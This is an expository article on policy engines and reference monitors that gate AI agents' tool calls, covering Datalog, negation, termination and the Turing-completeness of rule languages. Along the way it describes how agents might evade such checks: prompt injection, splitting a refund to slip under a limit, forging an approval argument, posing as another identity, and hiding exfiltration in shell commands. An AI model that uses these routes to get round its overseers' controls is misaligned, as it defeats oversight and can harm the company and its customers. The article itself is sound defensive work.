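# Policy engines for AI agents and the computing power of their rule languages

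## What a policy engine is and what it reads

A policy engine is software that applies written rules to a set of facts and returns a verdict, usually allow or deny, on a requested action. Operating systems and company networks have long used such software to decide who may open which file. More recently, developers have begun using it to check the actions of AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools in a loop until it reaches a goal. Those tools can pay out money, delete records or send mail, so developers need a way to decide which calls to allow.

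Rule languages differ in how much they can express. Some can only compare values and join the results with "and", "or" and "not". Others can express any computation, so no general method can determine whether every check will finish or what a policy permits. How much expressive power an agent's policy engine needs depends on what its rules have to read.

### Why the check sits outside the model

A language model produces text, some of which describes tool calls, such as paying a refund. An ordinary program reads that text and runs the tool. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a policy engine for agents, and its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* puts the policy check between the text and the tool. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so a sentence hidden in a customer's message can steer the next tool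 call. This attack is called prompt injection. A limit that exists only in the prompt depends on the same model the attacker is steering. Checks inside each tool's code resist this attack better, but they scatter the rules over many programs, which makes auditing hard.

Agents can go wrong without an attacker. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, compares them to the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, which keeps fetching water after the basin is full. In *Music To Build Agents By*, he describes this persistence as a more common problem than attacks or hallucinations. According to Microsoft, an agent can also bypass a control inside the environment it can inspect or influence.

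*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) provides some experimental evidence for this. It used a simulated airline help desk whose tools carry out any well-formed call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message. The researchers then added four small programs that compared each proposed change with the rules and the current database. Task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs reproduced the gain. Nearly all of it came from one check, on whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Another check was right only 5% of the times it fired, so a rule can still be bad when it is enforced outside the model. The same checks also blocked calls in 43 of 250 trials with the stronger GPT-5.2, which has since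 been superseded too, but nobody has replicated that result.

Strict checks can also reduce the number of tasks that agents complete. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested outside enforcement on imitations of two business services, Jira and ServiceNow. They work at Redpanda Data, which runs a system of this kind in production. In their main comparison, the share of trials in which protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through, fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Much of the lost work seems to have been done unsafely, because the rate of completions that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points.

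### The reference monitor

The design is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a US Air Force problem: people with different security clearances had to share one computer, and any of them might be malicious. The solution was a reference monitor, a component that runs whenever a program tries to reach data, devices or other programs, and checks whether the program's user is allowed to do so. The report required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every access, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

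In an agent system, the monitor and the policy engine do separate jobs. When the model proposes a tool call, the monitor intercepts it before it runs, gathers the facts that the rules need, and passes the call and the facts to the engine. The engine applies the rules and returns a verdict. If the verdict is "allow", the monitor runs the tool. If it is "deny", the monitor sends a refusal to the model, which may then try something else. In the AWS product, a gateway between the agent and its tools acts as the monitor. That product became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

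Of Anderson's requirements, the one on size matters most for rule languages. The security mechanism includes both the engine and the rules it runs, so keeping the monitor small helps little if nobody can analyse the policy it relies on.

### Requests, rules and verdicts

Suppose a customer-service agent works for Ana, a member of a company's support staff, and has three tools: `issue_refund`, `read_file` and `send_email`. Any refund over 500 needs approval from someone above Ana in the management chain. The model proposes to issue refund r17, for 800.

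The documentation of Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules, divides a request like this into four parts. The *principal* is whoever makes the request, here the agent acting on Ana's behalf. The *action* is `issue_refund`, the *resource* is the refund r17, and the *context* holds the remaining details, such as the amount. Products fill these parts differently. Under AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource is always the gateway, so the refund ID r17 would arrive in the context with the tool's other inputs.

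The principal is hard to specify because two parties are behind the call. An internet standard, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, lets one identity token name both the person whose rights are being used and the actor to whom that person has delegated some of them. How organisations should apply such standards to agents remains unsettled. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put "on behalf of" delegation to the public as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST.

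Besides the request, the engine has facts. A fact is a statement that the engine takes as true during an evaluation. Four matter here:

```
reports_to(ana, ben)
reports_to(ben, chloe)
refund(r17, 800)
approved(chloe, r17)
```

A rule derives a new fact or a verdict when its conditions hold. The company needs one rule that permits refunds of at most 500 and another that permits a larger refund if someone above Ana has approved it. The list has no fact placing Chloe above Ana, so the engine has to derive that from the two `reports_to` facts. The logic language Datalog performs this kind of derivation. If the second rule covered only Ana's direct manager, Ben, it would not permit r17, because Ben has approved nothing.

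Neither rule mentions `read_file` or `send_email`, so the engine refuses both. Under this convention, called *default deny*, the engine refuses any request that no rule permits. If the company forgets a rule, it loses some working time, whereas under the opposite convention the engine could allow a request it should have refused.

Many policies also contain rules that forbid actions. Suppose the company bars refunds on orders more than 90 days old, and r17 concerns such an order. One rule now permits the refund and another forbids it. In Cedar, as in many engines, the forbidding rule takes precedence. Cedar denies a request if any forbidding rule applies, allows it if only permitting rules apply, and denies it if no rule applies. The order of the rules makes no difference, and an auditor can rely on the 90-day rule without checking every permission that colleagues may add later.

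If evaluating a Cedar rule produces an error, the engine skips that rule, even if the rule forbids the action. If the order date is missing from r17's record, for example, the engine skips the 90-day rule and allows the refund because Chloe approved it. Cedar's designers chose this behavior because one faulty rule among a hundred could otherwise shut down a whole application. The engine reports any error with its decision, and an application that pays out money should refuse the request if there is an error.

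### Symbolic state

An engine's *symbolic state* is the set of discrete facts available to it, such as identities, roles, tool arguments, approvals and past events. The engine does not read the model's reasoning or evaluate its intentions. The reliability of its decisions therefore depends on where each fact came from, and especially on whether the model could have written it.

| Fact | Source | Can the model alter it? |
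|---|---|---|
| The agent acts for Ana | Signed identity token | No |
| Ana reports to Ben, and Ben to Chloe | Staff directory | Not unless a tool can edit the directory |
| The refund is r17 and the amount is 800 | Arguments of the tool call | Yes, the model wrote them |
| Chloe approved r17 | Approval system outside the agent's reach | No |
| Earlier refunds in this session | The monitor's log | Only by making further calls |

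A signed token is a short record that an identity service issues and signs with a cryptographic key. The agent does not hold the key, so it cannot change the record without breaking the signature. Millstone and colleagues add that the platform must attach the agent's identity outside the arguments of the call. Otherwise, an agent under a narrow policy could escape it by giving another name.

Arguments need different handling because the model supplies them. AWS gives the example of a bulk discount that depends on the customer's tier, which comes from the token, and on the order quantity, which comes from the model. A rule can safely limit an argument when the tool will act on that same value. If the model writes 400 when it should have written 800, the tool pays 400, which is still within the limit of 500. It isn't safe to treat an argument as evidence of a fact about the world, because the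 model can fill in something false. If the developers had given `issue_refund` a field called `approved_by`, the model could enter "chloe" even if Chloe had not approved r17. Approvals have to come from a system that the agent cannot write to.

Even if the amount is truthful, the model could get around the rule by paying the 800 as two refunds of 400. To catch this, the engine needs facts about earlier calls, which not every engine has. In AWS's schema for Cedar policies, the rules can read little beyond the caller's identity, the details in the token and the tool's inputs, so Ana's management chain would have to be in the token. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes another language, Dogwood, whose rules can also refer to earlier events in the session and to scores from outside services, such as an estimate of how likely a text is to be an attack. Such a score enters the symbolic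 state as a plain number, but it is only as reliable as the classifier that produced it.

### The two conditions behind any guarantee

A correct engine with correct rules guarantees something about an agent's behaviour only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action and the facts the engine reads are true. Anderson includes both conditions in his study, requiring that the mechanism always run and assuming that the system has identified its users. Millstone and colleagues also list both conditions among the assumptions of their proofs.

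Interception is easiest when the agent has a few well-defined tools and no other way to reach outside systems. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) describes a runtime that blocks all of the agent's network traffic except to the gateway. If the gateway permits only one refund per order, capped at the purchase price, the company can work out its largest possible loss without studying prompt injection.

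Interception is much harder when an agent can use a command line, because the text of a command may not show what it will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second leaks anything. Similarly, a Python script can open a network connection that isn't visible in the command that launches it. The paper's system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what it does, holds back its network requests, and applies the effects only if the policy permits them. On two sets of coding tasks, it stopped every attack that it could trace and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. Those figures exclude actions that passed through background services or databases. The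 system can block all such actions but cannot trace them in detail.

Ana's agent has no command line, so r17's weak point is more likely to be a crash in the check. The airline checks that Reddy and colleagues built let the call proceed if the check itself failed, which avoids false refusals but leaves the action unchecked. A check that *fails closed* denies the call when it fails.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) point out in *Agenra* that a compromised directory can supply a wrong entry even when the monitor follows its rule correctly. If an intruder edits the staff directory so that Ana reports to an accomplice, the monitor will accept the accomplice's approval. Their monitor also checks only that an approval exists and that nobody has used it before. It cannot check whether Chloe looked at the refund before approving it.

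If the fact `approved(chloe, r17)` records only the refund's number, the model could obtain Chloe's genuine approval for a refund of 800 and then issue r17 for 8,000. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore tie each approval to the exact call, and Millstone and colleagues require that it apply only to the stored copy that the approver saw. In what follows, Chloe's approval covers only r17 at 800.

### Whether the check finishes

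Even if a policy engine has accurate facts and intercepts every action, it must still return a verdict, and whether it always does depends on the rule language. Three terms from the theory of computation describe this problem.

A language is *Turing-complete* if it can express any computation that a general-purpose programming language can. Python is Turing-complete, but a language that can only compare an amount with 500 and combine such comparisons is not.

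A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, although many individual programs are easy to judge.

A question is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no. The halting problem is semi-decidable because one can run the program and answer yes if it stops, but a program still running after a year may stop tomorrow or never. A monitor can face the same wait when it holds r17 while a check written in a Turing-complete language runs. If the check hasn't finished after ten seconds, the delay alone doesn't show whether it is slow or will never finish.

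## Computing a verdict from facts and rules

A policy engine can compute a verdict by applying its rules to the facts repeatedly until they produce no new facts. Datalog uses this procedure in its simplest form. *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog* (Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca, 1989) presents Datalog as a language for querying databases, and researchers now use it for agents too. FORGE, a monitor described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), checks each tool call against a Datalog policy before the call runs.

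### The refund policy in Datalog

A Datalog rule has a *head* on the left, which is the fact that the rule derives, and a *body* on the right, which lists the conditions. The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Words with a capital letter are variables, which can take any values that make all the conditions true together. Four rules cover the refund policy:

```
above(X, Y) :- reports_to(X, Y).
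above(X, Z) :- reports_to(X, Y), above(Y, Z).

permit(R) :- refund(R, Amount), Amount <= 500.
permit(R) :- refund(R, Amount), Amount > 500,
             approved(M, R), above(ana, M).
```

Here `above(X, Y)` means that Y is above X in the management chain. The first rule places a direct manager above the people who report to them. Under the second rule, anyone above X's manager is also above X. This rule is recursive because `above` appears in both its head and its body, so the two rules can handle a chain of any length. Without recursion, the company would need a separate rule for each number of levels, and approvals from the top would stop counting whenever a reorganisation added a level.

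The last rule names Ana directly to keep the example short. A real policy would take her name from the signed token. Comparisons such as `Amount > 500` go slightly beyond pure Datalog, but they are harmless here because they only test numbers already in the facts.

### Working through the rounds

The engine starts with the four facts about Ana's managers, the refund and Chloe's approval. In each round, it applies every rule in every possible way to the facts it has so far and adds the results to them.

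| Round | New facts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `above(ana, ben)`, `above(ben, chloe)` | Each follows from a `reports_to` fact |
| 2 | `above(ana, chloe)` | Ana reports to Ben, and Chloe is above Ben |
| 3 | `permit(r17)` | The amount is over 500, and Chloe, who is above Ana, approved it |
| 4 | None | |

Round 4 adds no facts, so a fifth round would start from the same facts and add none. The engine has reached a *fixpoint*. It now looks up the result. The facts include `permit(r17)` and no rule has forbidden the refund, so the verdict is "allow".

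Suppose Chloe hasn't approved r17. Rounds 1 and 2 go as before, because the management chain is the same. In round 3 no approval matches the last rule, so the round adds no facts and the engine stops. The facts don't include `permit(r17)`, so under default deny the verdict is "deny".

That answer is justified only because the engine has reached the fixpoint. In the run with the approval, `permit(r17)` was still absent after round 2, and an engine that stopped there would have refused a valid refund. Further rounds can produce a missing permission only until the engine reaches the fixpoint. A monitor that fails closed may deny the call earlier, before the engine has determined whether the policy permits the refund.

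The order in which the engine applies the rules does not affect the final set of facts. *Modern Datalog*, a 2025 tutorial by Krötzsch, gives several equivalent definitions of that set. Under one that is useful to auditors, the set contains exactly the facts that have a proof. The proof of `permit(r17)` is a small tree with the permission at the root and the original facts at the leaves, and a few Datalog engines can print such trees. A refusal that comes from a forbidding rule also has a tree, which FORGE can send back to the agent as an explanation. A refusal by default has no tree because it occurs when there is no proof.

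### Why the evaluation finishes and what it costs

In Datalog, every variable in a rule's head must also appear in its body, so a rule can only combine names that the facts and rules already contain. With three people in the staff directory, there are three choices for each of the two places in `above(X, Y)`, so the engine can derive at most nine `above` facts. In general, a predicate (the name in front of the brackets) with *k* arguments over *n* constants has at most *n*<sup>*k*</sup> possible facts. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the engine must stop after a finite number of rounds.

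The bound holds even if the data is wrong. Suppose an error in the directory makes Chloe report to Ana, so the chain runs in a circle. The engine derives all nine `above` facts and stops, so it still reaches a verdict. But one of those facts is `above(ana, ana)`, so Ana could now approve her own large refunds. To prevent this, the company needs an extra condition in the last rule.

Rules that build new values, for example by repeatedly adding 1 to a number, would remove the bound, but pure Datalog does not allow such rules.

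Evaluation time depends on the number of constants and the number of variables in each rule. Krötzsch (2015), in *Foundations of Databases and Query Languages*, splits the calculation into two steps. First, the engine replaces each rule with all its instances by substituting constants for the variables. Second, it works out which facts follow, in time proportional to the number of instances. A rule with *v* variables over *n* constants has *n*<sup>*v*</sup> instances. The recursive rule has three variables, so a company with 1,000 employees would have a billion instances of it.

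If only the facts grow, *v* is fixed and the running time is polynomial in the number of constants, so Datalog is said to have polynomial *data complexity*. If the policy can grow too, the exponent can grow with it, and the worst case becomes exponential. For example, a predicate with ten arguments over 1,000 constants has 10<sup>30</sup> possible facts. No algorithm can avoid this exponential worst case, because Datalog rules can simulate a general computation that runs for exponentially many steps. *Complexity and Expressive Power of Logic Programming*, by Dantsin, Eiter and colleagues, surveys results of this kind.

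This division suits a policy engine because an agent can enlarge the log by making more calls but doesn't write the rules, so evaluation time grows at most polynomially with the size of the log. Real evaluations also tend to stay far below the bounds. Engines match conditions against existing facts instead of trying every combination, and if nobody in the company of 1,000 has more than eight people above them, there are at most 8,000 `above` facts to derive. Krötzsch's tutorial mentions a quality check of health records that ran 174 rules over 293 million facts. In a test on simulated customer-service tasks, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median time of less than one millisecond per verdict.

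### Starting from the request

The procedure so far is *forward chaining*, which starts from the facts and derives everything that follows from them. In a large company, most of this work is irrelevant to r17, because the engine also works out who stands above whom in every other department.

*Goal-directed search* starts from the request and works backwards. To prove `permit(r17)`, the engine looks for someone who approved the refund and finds Chloe. It then has to prove `above(ana, chloe)`. Ana doesn't report to Chloe directly, so the engine tries the recursive rule. Ana reports to Ben, so the engine now has to prove `above(ben, chloe)`, which is true because the directory lists Chloe as Ben's manager. The search doesn't examine the other departments.

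The programming language Prolog works this way. It searches depth-first, following one possible proof to its end before it tries another, so it can get stuck in a loop. In the faulty directory, Chloe reports to Ana. Suppose the only approval for r17 came from Dana, an accountant outside the chain. To prove `above(ana, dana)`, the engine tries `above(ben, dana)`, then `above(chloe, dana)`, then, because of the faulty entry, `above(ana, dana)` again. The right verdict is "deny", but the search repeats these steps until it runs out of memory. Forward chaining would have stopped after deriving its nine facts.

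A loop can also prevent the engine from finding a valid permission. Fodor's lecture slides, *Tabling*, show a search on a circular graph in which the engine never reaches the alternatives that come after an infinite branch.

Swapping the two conditions in the recursive rule makes the search for Dana loop even when the directory's management chain is correct, because each attempt to prove an `above` fact then starts with an attempt to prove another one. The order of two conditions joined by "and" doesn't change their logical meaning, but in plain Prolog it can determine whether the check ends.

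An engine can avoid such loops by *tabling*, which means remembering each goal it has tried and the answers found so far. This works better than abandoning any goal that comes up twice. According to *Linear Tabulated Resolution Based on Prolog Control Strategy*, checks that only cut loops can't catch every loop and also keep every valid answer, even in programs as simple as Datalog's. With tabling, when `above(ana, dana)` comes up for the second time, the engine suspends that branch and works on the others. It resumes the branch if a new answer to the goal appears. Here none does, so the engine marks the goal as finished with no answers, and the monitor can deny the refund.

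According to its manual, SWI-Prolog, a Prolog system with tabling, guarantees termination only if the program has no side effects or commands that cut the search short, and the values it handles stay within a bounded size. Whoever writes the rules also has to switch tabling on. In a forum post titled *Tabling doesn't work in 8.4.0?*, a user had copied the manual's example of a circular railway network but left the `:-` off the line that enables tabling. The query ran until it hit the one-gigabyte memory limit. In a policy engine, a slip like that could go unnoticed until a request sent the search around a circle.

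### Rules that contain "not"

In pure Datalog, adding a fact can add conclusions but never remove any. Policies often need conditions about what is absent. Suppose the company wants to forbid large refunds that lack a valid approval, so that no permission added later can let one through:

```
valid(R)  :- approved(M, R), above(ana, M).
forbid(R) :- refund(R, Amount), Amount > 500, not valid(R).
```

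If the engine can't derive `valid(r17)`, it treats the statement as false, so nobody has to keep a list of refunds without valid approval. Under this convention, called the *closed-world assumption*, anything that doesn't follow from the facts and rules counts as false.

The engine must not apply the convention too early. In round 1 it hasn't derived `valid(r17)`, because it hasn't yet established that Chloe is above Ana. If it evaluated the forbidding rule then, it would derive `forbid(r17)`. Two rounds later it would also derive `valid(r17)`, but the refund would already be forbidden.

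The engine solves this by running the rules in layers. It first runs the rules for `above` and `valid` to their fixpoint, and only then applies the rule for `forbid`. By then the list of valid approvals is complete, so a missing entry means that there is no valid approval.

A policy that allows such layers is *stratified*. To check this, we give each predicate a level number. The level of a rule's head must be at least as high as that of each ordinary condition in the body, and higher than that of each condition under a "not". In this example, `above` and `valid` can have level 1 and `forbid` level 2. Several numberings may work for a policy, and the textbook chapter *Negation in Datalog* proves that they all lead to the same result.

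For some policies no numbering works. Imagine that one employee writes a rule permitting any refund that isn't up for review, and another writes a rule sending any refund to review unless the policy permits it:

```
permit(R) :- refund(R, Amount), not review(R).
review(R) :- refund(R, Amount), not permit(R).
```

The first rule requires `permit` to have a higher level than `review`, and the second requires the opposite. Each rule looks sensible alone, but together they don't settle what should happen to r17. An engine that recomputed its conclusions in each round would derive both facts in round 1, since neither exists yet. In round 2 it would derive neither, since each now blocks the other, and it would alternate forever. An engine that applied one rule at a time would keep whichever fact it derived first, so the verdict on an 800 refund would depend on which rule came first in the file.

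Software can find this fault before the policy handles any request. It draws an arrow from each predicate in a rule's body to the predicate in the head, and marks the arrows that come from a "not". The policy is stratified exactly when no cycle of arrows includes a marked one. The test takes polynomial time in the size of the policy and needs no facts. Because the test uses only the predicates, it also rejects some policies that would cause no trouble with the company's actual data.

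Other languages accept such policies. Answer set programming, a relative of Datalog, returns each consistent outcome separately, so the two rules above would give one outcome in which the policy permits r17 and another in which it sends r17 to review. A monitor would need a convention to turn these into one verdict. *ToolGuardian* (2026) uses answer set programming to control agents' tools. One of its example rules denies any tool that can access both a command shell and the network, and a rule like that has only one outcome. Given the conflicting rules, SWI-Prolog can instead mark a fact as "undefined", and a monitor that fails closed would then deny the call.

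Stratified negation is enough for the refund policy, which needs neither of these. Stratified negation also keeps the useful properties of pure Datalog: evaluation always ends, the result is unique, and the data complexity is polynomial.

### Missing and outdated facts

The closed-world assumption is safe only if the facts are complete. Staff directories and approval systems can lag behind events, and the harm from a missing fact depends on the rule that uses it. In the table below, an outdated fact is one that is no longer true but is still in the database.

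| Rule | If the fact is missing | If the fact is outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Permit if Chloe approved the refund | Refuses a valid refund | Allows a refund after Chloe has withdrawn her approval |
| Forbid if the customer's account is frozen | Allows a refund to a frozen account | Refuses a refund after the freeze has ended |
| Permit if the account is *not* frozen | Allows a refund to a frozen account | Refuses a refund after the freeze has ended |
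| Forbid if there is *no* valid approval | Refuses a valid refund | Allows a refund after Chloe has withdrawn her approval |

In rules without "not", a missing fact makes a permission too strict and a prohibition too weak. An outdated fact has the opposite effect, and adding "not" to the condition reverses both effects. Default deny therefore protects the company when the missing fact would have supported a permission, but not when it would have supported a refusal.

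The company's ban on refunds for orders more than 90 days old has this weakness:

```
forbid(R) :- order_age(R, Days), Days > 90.
```

If the database has no order age for r17, the rule derives nothing, and Chloe's approval carries the refund through. Cedar would at least report an error here, but in Datalog an absent fact isn't an error, so nothing warns the monitor. Two more rules close the gap:

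```
dated(R)  :- order_age(R, Days).
forbid(R) :- refund(R, Amount), not dated(R).
```

Now the engine refuses any refund whose order age is unknown. The company could instead require a known age of at most 90 days in every rule that permits refunds, but if an employee later added a permission without that condition, the engine could again approve refunds for orders of unknown age.

These rules don't detect an outdated age. If the database still holds the age of 88 days recorded a week ago, the refund goes through although the order is now 95 days old. The engine can't distinguish an old value from a current one unless the facts include the time of recording. A simpler solution is for the monitor to recalculate the age for each request.

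Palumbo and colleagues handle one source of delay by having the monitor request a verdict only after the engine has received the record of every earlier event that may have influenced the action. That covers the agent's own messages and tool results, but a staff directory that updates overnight can still be a day behind. They also describe surplus links between events as conservative, because they can cause more blocking. This is true of rules that forbid an action because of something in its history. But if a rule permits an action because its history contains an approval, a surplus link could cause the engine to permit the action based on an unrelated approval.

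Tabling can add its own delay. The SWI-Prolog manual warns that stored answers don't update automatically when the facts behind them change. If Ana moves to another team and the directory records the move at once, the table may still hold the old answer that Chloe is above her. The software that updates the directory would also have to make the engine discard its stored answers.

*Policy Description Language for Authorization Using Logic-Based Programming* (Hashimoto, Tsuji and colleagues, 2026), a translation of their 2010 paper, compares a logic-based engine with a working system. Hashimoto and colleagues rewrote the policy of SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, in a Datalog-based language and ran it on a Prolog system with tabling. Its answers differed from SELinux's on 7,879 of about 15.1 million queries, or about 0.05%. However, neither system granted any permission in 14.2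 million of the matching cases. The mismatches equal about 0.9% of the 875,644 cases in which both granted the same permissions. Hashimoto and colleagues traced the mismatches to security labels that SELinux had created while it was running, and concluded that the fix had to come from outside the decision engine.

Other facts are uncertain even when the database is complete and current. If Ana's agent runs a redaction tool over a customer's file, the tool may have missed something. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) takes the probability of such a failure from the tool's past record and carries it through the Datalog derivation to the file the agent is about to send. A company using this method would still have to decide how small the probability must be before the monitor lets the agent send the file.

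## Checking whether a rule language can express any computation

Pure Datalog always finishes because its rules can only recombine values that the facts already contain. If recursive rules can build new values, termination is no longer guaranteed and the language may be able to express any computation, as Datalog can with the addition of a single function symbol.

### Numbers without an upper limit

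Logic languages can represent whole numbers with one constant and one function symbol. Let `z` stand for zero and `s(X)` for the number after X, its *successor*. Then `s(z)` is 1 and `s(s(z))` is 2. The function symbol doesn't calculate anything. It only wraps one term in another. Pure Datalog has no function symbols, and two lines show what happens when we add one:

```
number(z).
number(s(X)) :- number(X).
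```

In round 1 the engine derives that 1 is a number, in round 2 that 2 is a number, and so on. Every round adds a fact, so the engine never reaches a fixpoint.

Some designers choose rule languages that are far from Turing-complete. *Al-Ghasali* (2026), a system that derives rulings of Islamic law from formal rules, uses neither function symbols nor variables. Once its rules are compiled, looking up a verdict takes constant time.

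A language isn't Turing-complete just because its rules can run forever. The two rules above can only count up, and it is easy to tell which facts they will derive. To express any computation, rules must also be able to count down and do something different when the count is zero.

### A two-counter machine made of rules

A *two-counter machine* has a finite list of instructions and two counters, each of which can hold a whole number of any size. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, or test whether a counter is zero and subtract 1 if it isn't. In 1967 Marvin Minsky proved that such a machine can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

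The simulation cuts the tape at the reading head and treats each half as a binary number whose last digit lies next to the head. Moving the head halves one number and doubles the other, give or take 1. To double a number, the machine repeatedly subtracts 1 from its counter and adds 2 to an empty counter. Each half of the tape needs its own counter and a spare, so this takes four counters. To reduce the four to two, the machine stores their values *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* as the single number 2<sup>*a*</sup>3<sup>*b*</sup>5<sup>*c*</sup>7<sup>*d*</sup> in one counter and uses the other for intermediate results. Adding 1 to *a* doubles the stored number, and *c* is zero exactly when the stored number isn't divisible by 5. The resulting machine is exponentially slower than the original, but it halts on exactly the same inputs.

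Rules with a successor function can run a two-counter machine directly. Let `at(q1, A, B)` mean that the machine has reached instruction q1 with the values A and B in its counters. The following policy contains a small machine that adds B to A:

```
at(q2, s(z), s(s(z))).                 % start with A = 1, B = 2
at(q2, s(A), B) :- at(q1, A, B).       % add 1 to A
at(q1, A, B)    :- at(q2, A, s(B)).    % B is not zero: subtract 1
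at(halt, A, z)  :- at(q2, A, z).       % B is zero: halt

permit(r17)     :- at(halt, A, B).
```

The subtraction rule applies only if B has the form `s(...)`, so it can't apply at zero. The engine starts from the first line and derives one new fact in each round:

| Round | New fact, with the counters as ordinary numbers |
|---|---|
| 1 | `at(q1, 1, 1)` |
| 2 | `at(q2, 2, 1)` |
| 3 | `at(q1, 2, 0)` |
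| 4 | `at(q2, 3, 0)` |
| 5 | `at(halt, 3, 0)` |
| 6 | `permit(r17)` |
| 7 | None |

The machine has computed that 1 plus 2 is 3, and the engine permits the refund. If the policy's author forgets to subtract and writes `at(q1, A, s(B))` in the head of the third rule, B stays at 2 while A increases to 2, 3, 4 and so on. The machine never halts, so the engine derives new facts forever without reaching `permit(r17)`.

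At most one rule applies to each state of the machine, so the engine derives `at` facts for exactly the states the machine passes through. The engine can therefore derive `permit(r17)` if and only if the machine halts. The same translation works for every two-counter machine, and so for every program. An algorithm that gave the right verdict under every such policy would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

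Dantsin and colleagues reach the same conclusion through arithmetic. A few rules with `s(X)` define addition and multiplication, so one more rule can permit r17 if a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

Rules that can express any computation are more dangerous when they interpret data that somebody else supplies, since no company would write a counter machine into its refund policy on purpose. A *universal* machine takes another program as its input, and logic rules with only one condition each can simulate such a machine. The policy then stays fixed while the programs it runs are supplied as facts. Evaluation time is polynomial for a fixed Datalog policy, but it has no bound for a fixed policy of this kind. If the starting data came from an argument of a tool call, the model,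 or an attacker steering it, could choose the program.

### Default deny without a fixpoint

A Datalog engine can safely refuse request r17 by default once it has reached the fixpoint, but it may never reach the fixpoint if the policy encodes a counter machine.

If the machine halts, the engine derives the permission after a finite number of rounds. If the machine returns to an earlier state with the same counter values, the engine derives nothing new, so it has reached a fixpoint and can safely deny the refund. But if the machine keeps reaching new combinations of state and counter values, the engine keeps deriving new facts without reaching a fixpoint, and it can't always determine whether it will eventually derive the permission.

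Permission is therefore semi-decidable. Forward chaining eventually confirms every permission that exists, but it may run forever when there is none. No procedure can do the same for refusals. If one existed, we could run it alongside the search for a permission until one of them finished, which would again solve the halting problem.

The situation reverses if the halting rule forbids the refund:

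```
permit(r17).
forbid(r17) :- at(halt, A, B).
```

Now the right verdict is "allow" exactly when the machine never halts, so the engine can confirm a refusal but can't always confirm that the refund is allowed. If it allows r17 as soon as it finds the permission, it may pay a refund that the policy forbids. If it waits for a fixpoint, it may hold a valid refund forever.

| Rule about halting | The machine halts | The machine runs forever through new states |
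|---|---|---|
| Permits r17 | The engine finds the permission and allows the refund | The refund should be denied, but the search never ends |
| Forbids r17, which another rule permits | The engine finds the prohibition and denies the refund | The refund should be allowed, but the search never ends |

A time limit that fails closed also affects the two policies differently. If the policy permits a refund when its machine halts, the limit wrongly refuses only refunds whose machines halt too late. If the policy forbids a refund when its machine halts, the limit refuses every refund whose machine runs forever through new states, even though the policy allows them.

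Running the rules in layers doesn't guarantee an answer, because the engine must finish a lower layer before it can evaluate a "not" in the next one, and the lower layer may never finish. Dantsin and colleagues report that each added layer of negation makes it harder to decide what a logic program with function symbols implies. Even an algorithm that could look up whether any given program halts could not decide all policies with one such layer.

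### Features to look for

A counter machine needs storage that can grow without limit and a way to repeat steps until a condition holds. Rule languages can provide these in several ways, so it helps to check a language's documentation for each of the following.

| Feature | Signs of it in the documentation |
|---|---|
| Function symbols or nested data in recursive rules | A rule can build a longer list or a deeper record from one it derived earlier |
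| Unbounded arithmetic in recursive rules | A rule can derive a fact about N + 1 from the same kind of fact about N |
| Rules that write facts | Actions such as "insert", "assert" or "modify" can set off further rules |
| Unrestricted loops | The language has `while`, or functions that can call themselves |
| Callbacks to host code | Rules can call *foreign functions*, which are written in another language such as Java or C++ |

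These features can enter a policy by accident, arithmetic perhaps most easily. Suppose the company wants approvals only from managers at most three levels above Ana, and an employee writes rules to count the levels:

```
distance(ana, 0).
distance(Y, N + 1) :- distance(X, N), reports_to(X, Y).
```

With a correct directory, the engine places Ben at distance 1 and Chloe at distance 2, and stops. With the faulty entry in which Chloe reports to Ana, it places Ana at distance 3, Ben at 4, Chloe at 5, and so on forever. The engine finished evaluating the `above` rules on the same directory. Adding the condition `N < 3` to the second rule restores the guarantee that the engine stops, and the company has no use for larger distances.

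### Prolog and production rules

Prolog has function symbols and recursion, and *Turning 30* (2020), a survey of programs that learn logical rules from examples, describes it as Turing-complete. Tabling doesn't change this, because it guarantees termination only when values are bounded in size, and a counter can grow without limit.

Prolog can even fail to confirm a permission that exists. The small adding machine halts after five steps, but if its starting fact comes after the rules in the file, Prolog tries the rule that adds 1 to A before it reaches that fact. It then works backwards through ever larger values of B and never finds the proof. Prolog finds the proof at once if the starting fact comes first.

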